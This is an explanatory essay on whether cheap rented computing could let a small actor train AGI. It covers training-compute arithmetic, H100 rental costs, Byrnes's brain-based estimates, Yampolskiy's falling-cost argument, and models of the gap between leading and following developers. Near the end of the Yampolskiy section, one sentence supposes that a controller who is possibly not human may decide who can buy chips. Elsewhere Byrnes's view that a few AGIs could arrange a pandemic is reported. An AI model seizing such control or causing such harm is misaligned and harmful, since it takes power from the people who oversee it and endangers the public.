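# Could cheap on-demand computing let a small actor train AGI?

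## What a training run consumes and how computing is rented

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled human. The companies trying to build it train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Yet anyone with a payment card can rent the same kinds of chip by the hour or the second, and some people expect this to let one person or a small firm train AGI. Whether they are right depends largely on how much computation the training takes and how much that computation costs to rent.

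### Training and its unit of measurement

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start at random values, so the model's output is gibberish at first. Training adjusts them using a large amount of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual one, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text at a level that requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Engineers call this stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they tune the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding.

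Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second.) The total does not depend on how the developer spreads out the work, so a thousand chips running for a month perform as many FLOP as a hundred of the same chips running for ten months. Training compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, says in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that the figure is worth recording because models with more training compute perform better, so comparing two models requires the figure for each.

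For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a short rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the six comes from in C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two FLOP per parameter, or 2N in total. The program then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

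Llama 3, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out post-training and ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage, though by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues that work adds only about 4% for Llama 3 at the passage length Meta mostly used. Using the wrong N causes a bigger error. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and N should include only those active parameters. Trinity Large, an open model whose compute *UberWeb* (2026) tabulates, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token.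 Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all its parameters would overstate that thirtyfold. Outsiders know neither N nor D for many commercial models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts its compute figure for GPT-4 in the least certain of three grades, which means the true figure may be up to 31 times higher or lower.

### From FLOP to dollars

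You can also calculate a training run's compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Epoch AI estimates that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train, based on the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days at an assumed 30% of its top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing a run's compute by the cost of renting the chips gives the compute per dollar.

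The Nvidia H100 is a widely rented AI chip (GPU). Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a number format common in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, and according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, the speed without it is half as high, or about 990 trillion (roughly 10^15) FLOP/s.

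No training run reaches this speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50% of the peak. Meta got 38–43% with Llama 3. In one set-up, with 16,384 H100s, each chip averaged 400 trillion FLOP/s. At 40%, one chip running for one hour (a GPU-hour) delivers:

10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

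In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Three dollars is a fair round figure between them, though the price has changed considerably over the years. Dividing 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour by three dollars gives the standard conversion of about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

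| Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $21,000 | 3 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $210,000 | 32 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $2.1 million | 320 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million | 3,200 |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $210 million | 32,000 |
| 10^27 | 690 million | $2.1 billion | 320,000 |

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.5 million at the lower of the two October prices and 50% of peak speed, or about $3.3 million at the higher price and 30% of peak speed. This uncertainty matters little because the rows differ by factors of ten. A more serious problem is that these figures cover only the final run, and a developer also has to pay for everything else, such as failed experiments, salaries and data.

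On these terms, Llama 3 405B would cost about $79 million to train on rented chips. A small actor, meaning a person or organisation without its own data centre, has far less money. Three budgets cover the range, from a hobbyist's savings to a well-funded start-up's capital. What each budget can buy can be roughly judged by comparison with the compute used to train older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists this figure for several, including OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022).

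| Budget | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparable past run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3,300 | 4.8 × 10^21 | A small GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters (4.8 × 10^21) |
| $1 million | 330,000 | 4.8 × 10^23 | The full GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23), with a third of the money left over |
| $10 million | 3.3 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | Nearly two runs of PaLM (2.5 × 10^24 each) |

Some useful recent models also fall within these budgets. Based on the totals in *UberWeb*, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, would cost about $400,000 to train, and Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion, about $3.5 million. Both are better than a 2020 model trained with the same amount of computing would have been, because methods have improved since then. The tables show what a given amount of computing costs, but the ability it produces changes from year to year.

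### How renting developed

The idea of renting computing is older than the personal computer. In a speech at MIT in 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might become a public utility like the telephone. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes him as saying, "Each subscriber needs to pay only for the capacity he actually uses."

Before Amazon EC2 opened in August 2006, companies usually bought their servers and wrote them off over three or five years, or paid monthly under an annual commitment, as Jeff Barr of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, recalls in *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon EC2*. EC2 charged by the hour instead. Customers paid ten cents an hour for a virtual machine about as powerful as a modest server processor of the day, and could run up to 20 of them. Barr's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, imagines a developer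 in a dorm room writing the next great search algorithm without remortgaging a house to pay for servers, much as some people now hope a small actor could train AGI. Some customers did grow faster than owned hardware would have allowed. In early 2008, Animoto went from fewer than 100 machines to 3,400 in a week. AWS introduced billing by the second in 2017.

By then Amazon also had a service, Lambda, that let customers run code without managing a server. AWS (2014) announced it that November. A customer uploaded code, an event such as an image upload set it running, and Amazon charged for the computing time in steps of 100 milliseconds. This is called serverless computing, although the provider still runs servers. *Cloud Programming Simplified* (Jonas, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for the name: the service must scale automatically, without the customer reserving anything,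 and it must charge by use. At the time, a Lambda function could run for 15 minutes at most and use 3 gigabytes of memory. Those limits are ample for resizing a photograph, but a training run lasts for weeks, and the parameters of Llama 3 405B alone fill some 800 gigabytes.

Demand for AI chips then brought a new group of sellers, the GPU clouds or "neoclouds", which mainly rent out GPUs. The older clouds adapted too. Since 2023 Amazon has let customers book a block of GPUs for a future date and a fixed period, now up to six months, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*. Serverless services also added GPUs. *Run your AI inference applications on Cloud Run with NVIDIA GPUs* (Randive and He, 2024) announced them for Google's serverless platform, intended for small open models. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A project that uses these GPUs in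 a region for the first time automatically gets only three and has to request more, according to Google Cloud's *GPU support for services*.

The serverless provider Modal draws its GPUs from many clouds and keeps some idle to absorb sudden demand. *Recycling the World Computer*, a talk for the company by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin, rates five background jobs that could fill the idle chips. Training a language model across them ranks last, behind protein folding, physics simulation and two kinds of inference. Training needs constant traffic between chips, and the idle ones may be in different regions and become unavailable with little notice. The ranking covers leftover capacity, so it is weak evidence about training on a cluster that a customer books whole.

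A project could also get computing power from volunteers instead of renting it. Since 2023, Google's Chrome browser has supported WebGPU, an interface that lets a web page run calculations on the visitor's graphics chip. In principle, volunteers could join a large pool of machines just by opening a page.

The terms on which a customer rents affect both the price and the risk. Amazon's current versions, in AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, are typical:

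- On-demand renting carries no commitment. The customer pays by the second and can stop at any time.
- Reserved renting gives a discount in return for a commitment, at Amazon one or three years. A booked block of GPUs is a shorter relative of it.
- Spot renting offers unused capacity at a much lower price, on the condition that the seller can take it back, so the job must survive interruption.

With serverless computing, unlike all of these, the customer never chooses or manages a machine. The standard conversion assumes a rate close to the on-demand rate.

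### What "reaching AGI" could mean

Forecasts about compute often concern transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so either could arrive without the other. A single AGI running slowly on a few rented chips might change very little, while many narrower systems could together transform an economy. An estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI therefore does not apply to AGI without further argument.

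The claim that a small actor could train AGI is also ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about it sometimes mean different things by it.

Cheaper computing does not by itself make a small actor likely to train AGI first, because large actors benefit from lower prices too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, reports that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If both trends hold, and rental prices follow the chips, the share of a frontier model's training compute that a fixed budget can buy will shrink by a factor of about 3.4 every year. The largest known AI data centre already has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could do $10 million worth of training in a little over two hours. To train AGI first, a small actor would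 need something the large ones lack and cannot quickly copy, most plausibly a better method.

Steady trends matter much more to whether a small actor could ever train AGI than to whether it could do so first, because the first question involves no rival or deadline. As an illustration, if AGI took 10^27 FLOP with the methods of some future date, the run would cost about $2.1 billion, some 200 times the largest of the three budgets, $10 million. If rental prices fell as fast as chip performance per dollar improved and nothing else changed, that budget would be enough after about thirteen years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. Expecting this is consistent with thinking that a small actor has almost no chance of being first.

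Whether a small actor could train AGI soon after the first success depends on how long it takes for repeating that success to become cheap. Falling prices shorten this delay, as do published methods, staff who leave the leading developers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A small actor who starts from an open-weight model has not trained AGI from scratch, but may end up with much the same system. For a government that wants to control AGI by supervising a few large companies, the length of the delay probably matters more than who trains AGI first, because it determines how long such supervision can work.

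## The case that a small actor could build AGI

Some researchers think that AGI needs little computing and that everyone, including the large developers, lacks the right algorithm. Others think a small actor could succeed without a new idea by waiting, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a training run that only the largest developers can afford today will eventually fit a modest budget. Cheap rented computing matters far more to the second argument than to the first.

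### The brain as an upper bound

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has worked out the first argument in detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks how much computing it would take to run an AGI, leaving training aside at first. By AGI he means a system that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also allows engineers about three years to make the method efficient once it is widely known. On those terms, he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

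His starting point is that the human brain is itself a general intelligence, so an AGI should not need more computing than a brain does. Neurons send each other pulses, or spikes, through junctions called synapses. Counting the spikes gives a rough measure of the brain's work:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second

Byrnes took this method from Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, but Carlsmith allowed for up to 10^15 synapses and for 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, so his range runs up to 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes uses lower figures for both. He traces the higher synapse count to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up at once. He thinks one FLOP per spike is enough because, on one plausible account, the synapses of the cortex's main type of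 neuron do little more than a few logical ANDs and ORs. That leaves at most about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

Byrnes considers this bound very conservative, because an AGI would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly more computation. The same is true of imitating a games console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled even on a PC a thousand times faster than the console. Looser imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that implementing the brain's methods directly would take perhaps 100 times less computation than simulating its cells, but he does not justify that number.

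Chess offers some support for this case. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Byrnes quotes, pointed out in 2018 that a program can beat any human at chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked and found that such a program has under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People once thought chess drew on all of human intelligence. Doing science may also take less than a human brain, though Christiano called this only conceivable.

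Memory looks like a harder problem. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a graphics card holds. Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less than that. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it knows 100 times more vocabulary, gossip and general facts than any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fill 1 gigabyte. It occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. That is under 100 billion bits, or about one bit for every thousand synapses. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same total. Byrnes suggests that the brain has so many more synapses than bits because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

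In corrections from June 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A store that large would no longer fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A good learner may have to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, most of them false, in case one starts to look right. He left his 75% and 85% figures unchanged, partly because he thinks people draw on only a small part of their memory at any moment.

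A reader raised an objection about hardware that is harder to dismiss. Most of the brain's connections are idle at any given instant, but a GPU reaches its top speed only on solid blocks of numbers, so it would have to process the idle connections too. The reader estimated that this would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound, and thought that just reading the connections from memory fast enough would take 100 GPUs. Byrnes answered that artificial networks don't seem to need so much extra computation. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it, while the language areas of the cortex use ten times as much in the third of a second it takes to think a thought. Under the six-FLOP-per-parameter rule, GPT-3 uses about 10^12 FLOP, so the cortex uses only about three times as much. The comparison also assumes that processing one token achieves about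 as much as one human thought, a likeness Byrnes himself calls vague.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long warned that a small team could build AGI, goes much further. In a conversation quoted by Byrnes, he said a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence to run on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if humans, given long enough, got it to run on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He thinks a 286 may be too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of a live video feed, and he doubts that its maximum of 16 megabytes of memory would hold enough knowledge of the world. Yudkowsky also thought humans might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to running it on the 1995 computer. His claim is about the eventual limits of software, so it gives little reason to expect a small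 actor to build AGI this century.

### From running an AGI to training one

We cannot work out the cost of building an AGI just from an estimate for running one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, explains in a post on Carlsmith's report that training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. The amounts of hardware needed for training and for running are related, but the ratio between them could be almost anything.

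Byrnes bases his ratio on humans: raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as that engineer's next year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap except that different algorithms behave differently. He concludes that if the human ratio applies to AGI and a gaming PC can run one, people could also train one on hardware that no government can trace.

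A rough illustration puts a price on this. Suppose that training an AGI takes as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, and that the brain works at Byrnes's upper bound:

10^14 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 FLOP

That much computing costs about $200,000 at the standard conversion, and 32 rented H100s could supply it in three months. Training GPT-3 took three times as much, so if the illustration is right, OpenAI already had enough computing in 2020 and lacked only the method.

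Byrnes's own estimate is now lower. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that something like one gaming GPU would be enough to train an AGI as well as run it, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If PaLM is the reference, that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $5,000. He expects a training run to last a couple of weeks. A single RTX 4090 at its top speed would take most of a year to perform that many FLOP, so finishing in a couple of weeks would require about 25 of them, which would still be cheap. The guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he supports it in the essay only by referring to his 2023 post.

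With numbers like these, the price of cloud computing hardly matters. If it rose tenfold, the 30-year example would cost $2 million, which a start-up could still raise. A tenfold fall would not bring anyone closer to finding the algorithm, and someone who already had it could buy a few gaming cards instead of renting. But if the reader who estimated the brain's computation at 10^17 FLOP/s was right, the same 30 years would take 10^26 FLOP and cost about $210 million, and a small actor would have to wait for prices to fall.

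### Finding the algorithm

Byrnes agrees that nobody knows how to build such a system, and notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking. He bases his case that there is something to find on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells, and he thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm applied everywhere. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. He infers from this that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He doubts that language models will ever become AGI.

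If a simple and hugely valuable algorithm exists, it is fair to ask why no one has found it. Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes go undiscovered for a long time, as wheeled suitcases did. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and that confusion about how to infer causes from data lasted for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He also expects people to find the algorithm, using language models only as research aids, much as programmers use code editors. If he is wrong and the models can find it, the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on have a good chance of getting it first.

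Critics of the brain comparison say that a calculation based on one lifetime leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that tuned a newborn's brain to learn efficiently. Byrnes accepts that evolution did some tuning, for example of the network's layout and learning settings, but thinks a small team could reproduce it by trial and error. In his later essay he adds that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chimpanzee brain may already contain most of the elaborate structure. The small genome limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to find, just as a one-line password may take centuries to guess. Trial and error also costs money, and about fifty full runs at $200,000 each would use up a $10 million budget.

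If a small team found the algorithm, a large company could copy it and run it on far more hardware. Byrnes accepts that a bigger AGI would almost certainly be more capable. He argues that the small one would still matter, because one or a few AGIs as able as von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a deadly pandemic. This would be true even if more powerful systems existed, and the owners of those systems might fail to protect everyone else or never try.

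He also thinks a small team might reach AGI first. Researchers collectively run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, and a start-up or university group with a promising method might push it to human level on the machines it has. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take at most about 30 person-years of further work, and no more than two years, to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals little time to react. Once the method was public, tens of thousands of actors could use it. Language models needed a long series of improvements to become efficient, but in a July 2026 note he attributes this to their dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI would not share.

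Byrnes's expectation of such speed is the least secure part of his case. He expects it mainly because he believes that intelligence has a simple core, which nobody has found. He adds that he can't think of any obstacle that would take longer to remove, but new technologies often meet unforeseen obstacles. Large companies can also run the kind of search he expects to succeed, by dividing their chips among thousands of small experiments instead of using them for one giant run.

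### Waiting for the price to fall

The argument from falling costs doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, gave a blunt version of it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He said people used to ask how long it would be before AGI, but should now ask how much it would cost. In his words, "it's $1 trillion today it's $1 billion next year", and "in a few years" it would be $1 million.

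He bases this on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that today's methods keep producing more capable models as developers add compute. He saw no sign of diminishing returns, and said that people building more capable systems "don't need to invent anything". If so, today's methods could produce AGI with enough compute. He said in another interview, quoted in Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*, that anyone with the money for enough compute "can build it today", though he admitted that this might mean buying all the compute in the world. On this argument, the price of that compute then falls each year until a small actor can pay it. He told Fridman that training AGI is now a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but that if a desktop computer were powerful enough in five years, "Any kid in the garage can train a model." Laws that limit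 the size of training runs would then be impossible to enforce.

The wait depends on today's cost C, the small actor's budget B, and the factor g by which the cost falls each year:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Cutting the cost from $1 trillion to $1 million, a millionfold fall, would take about 35 years at the recent 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar (g = 1.49). To do it in five, costs would have to fall about sixteenfold every year, and most of that would have to come from better algorithms. Yampolskiy's timetable therefore depends on a good deal of invention, even if the small actor doesn't have to do it. The timetable is already behind, because it put billion-dollar AGI in 2025, and in September 2026 he was still describing AI as "so close to human level" on the podcast The Great Simplification.

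The argument doesn't depend on the timetable, though. When Fridman objected that the fall in price might take decades, Yampolskiy said he could accept that. On hardware progress alone, a run of 10^27 FLOP would fit a $10 million budget after about 13 years and a $1 million budget after 19. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed each year to a third of the previous year's level, a rate chosen only for illustration, the run would fit the $1 million budget after about five years.

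The price of rented computing is central here. If progress came only from hardware, a doubling of rents would delay the date when a small actor could build AGI by 21 months, and if rents stopped falling, that date would never come. AGI itself could raise rents. Renting an H100 for a year at $3 an hour costs about $26,000, well below a skilled engineer's salary. If one chip could run an AGI that did an engineer's job, employers would have good reason to outbid a hobbyist for it.

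The argument also assumes a fixed starting cost for AGI, and its supporters disagree with Byrnes about whether today's methods have one. If he is right that language models will never become AGI, no amount of money can produce it with today's methods, and falling prices only make the wrong kind of model cheaper. If Yampolskiy is right, a small actor doesn't need the algorithm that Byrnes is worried about. It is reasonable to believe that one of the two arguments will turn out to be sound, but each is much weaker if the other's view of language models is correct.

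Yampolskiy expects the leading labs to build superintelligence before any small actor does. On The Great Simplification, he said they would get there "probably next year", though he later added that he didn't know how long the process would take once AI began to improve itself. He also said that the cost of tokens was collapsing, but that is the price of running models, not training them, and he cited it to argue that shortages of energy and materials would not hold the labs back. If his forecast is right, superintelligence will already exist by the time training becomes cheap enough for a small actor. Whoever is in control by then, human or not, may have decided who is allowed to buy chips.

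## The case that the biggest spenders get there first, and whether others catch up

Cheap computing could let a small actor train AGI and still leave it as far behind the leaders as before, because lower prices help large buyers too. Researchers who have modelled this generally expect the leaders to reach each new ability first. It is less clear whether their lead lasts, and that depends on how one measures it.

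### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips did more work per dollar, and better algorithms needed less work. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one expression:

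p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h turns money into FLOP, and f_a turns FLOP into the model's performance p. The standard conversion is a value of f_h at 2026 prices. Both functions improve over time, so the same money produces a better model each year.

The improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that every budget can buy, including the largest (the performance effect).

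Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor that tries to build the best models in the world, a smaller company that doesn't try to lead, and an individual or small research group. At the start, none can train a model with a certain ability, "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor gets there first. The smaller company follows after more progress, and eventually the individual does too. Meanwhile, the large investor has kept improving its models. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give a version in which X is a dangerous ability, and by the time the smaller company reaches it, the large investor already has a more dangerous one, Y.

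The timeline has no dates, but it is easy to supply some for illustration. Suppose that X costs $1 billion to train when it first appears. At the rates used earlier for chips (49% a year) and algorithms (a third of the compute each year), the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. A company with $10 million could then train X after 3.1 years. A budget of $1 million would be enough after 4.6 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 would have to wait 7.7 years. If the large investor still spent $1 billion on each run, its newest model would have 100 times the effective compute of X when the $10 million company caught up. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.)

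### What the timeline assumes

Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's budget stays the same, that efficiency improves equally for everyone, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions, and most of the changes help the leaders.

The biggest training budgets have grown from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly as much as $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the large investor in the example above raised its spending 3.6-fold a year, it would spend about $50 billion on a run by the time the $10 million company reached X, and its newest model would have 5,000 times the effective compute of X. Smaller professional developers are also far behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

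Cheaper training could in principle lead the large companies to spend less. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* compares water, where greater efficiency has often increased total consumption, with cars, where it has mostly just cut fuel bills. For AI, the outcome depends on whether companies can use it in place of other things they buy. If they can, they will move more of their spending to AI as it gets cheaper. A system that could do nearly any intellectual job would replace much of what companies now pay for, so AGI seems likely to attract more spending.

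The gains in efficiency are not equally available either. In 2019, OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues say that such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and researchers who discover them independently. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outside customers pay.

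Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much private methods matter. They tracked the training compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Over the period they studied, this requirement fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included. Shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally. But at the frontier, proprietary methods mattered much less than the amount of compute, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without superior access to compute are likely to fall behind there. The falling requirement helps a small actor train a capable model cheaply, but one trying to train the best model would probably still be at a disadvantage.

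DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute, which seemed to show that better methods could make up for a smaller budget. An article in Just Security countered with the performance effect, in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can apply the same improvements to much larger clusters. This argument holds if they can learn or rediscover the improvements quickly. DeepSeek makes that easy by openly sharing many of its advances, but a small actor that wanted to keep a lead would have good reason not to publish its own.

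Dropping the third assumption mostly helps the followers. A leader can sell access to its model over the internet, publish the parameters, or have them stolen. The smaller company in the timeline could then have X long before it could afford to train it. If it only bought access, though, the leader could cut it off.

### Diminishing returns

A developer with 100 times as much compute as its rivals need not have a much more capable model. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment could hardly improve them. Pilz and colleagues accept that a ceiling of this kind lets followers catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something similar happens to language models in general. They call a model "meek" if its developer trains it on a small, fixed budget.

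They measure ability by loss, the error that training reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. For a model trained with compute C, Gundlach and colleagues use:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

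with A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. L₀ is the unavoidable part, and the rest is avoidable loss that more compute can remove. Because α is small, doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the avoidable loss.

Now let a leader and a follower start with the same effective compute, C₀. Better chips and algorithms multiply both actors' effective compute by g each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by s each year, while the follower's budget stays fixed. After t years, the difference between their losses is:

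gap = A(g^t × C₀)^(−α) − A((g × s)^t × C₀)^(−α)

The unavoidable part cancels out. If the avoidable loss at the start is 1, this simplifies to:

gap = g^(−αt) − (g × s)^(−αt)

The table uses shared progress of 4.5-fold a year, spending growth of 3.6-fold a year and an exponent of 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues use slightly slower shared progress, 3.9-fold a year, and almost the same values for the other two, which gives a ten-year gap of 0.10 instead of 0.085.

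| Years | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap | Follower's loss divided by leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 0.085 | 7.2 |

The leader pulls ahead at first, then runs out of loss to remove while the follower still has plenty. After ten years the leader is spending 366,000 times as much as the follower, yet the gap is smaller than it was after one year. It is widest at:

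t = ln[ln(g × s) / ln g] / (α × ln s)

which is about 3.1 years here. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, would move the peak to about ten years on Gundlach and colleagues' own figures.

A follower starts to fall behind when its budget can no longer pay to train a leading model. For a $10 million budget that was around 2021, judging by the costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the gap would have been widest in about 2024 and would now be shrinking. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the research, also suggests that the advantages of heavily funded models may already have peaked.

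A gap of 0.085 means that the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 9% higher, on a geometric average. Gundlach and colleagues also work out how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5% chance of error, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 12 tokens when the gap is widest and 31 after ten years, or a sentence or two, so the models are still fairly easy to tell apart at that point, at least for an observer who can see their probabilities. After twenty years the observer would need about 280 tokens.

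The forecast also depends on how much progress is shared. If the leader improved as fast as before but kept some of its methods secret, so that the follower's effective compute only doubled each year, the gap after ten years would be 0.33, about four times as large. It would still shrink eventually, but a small actor might not be willing to wait that long.

Spending growth matters less. If the follower has $10 million, the leader in the table would spend $3.7 trillion on a single run after ten years, which is hard to believe. But if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years, the ten-year gap would fall only from 0.085 to 0.06. Gundlach and colleagues tried a similar halt in investment and found it made little difference.

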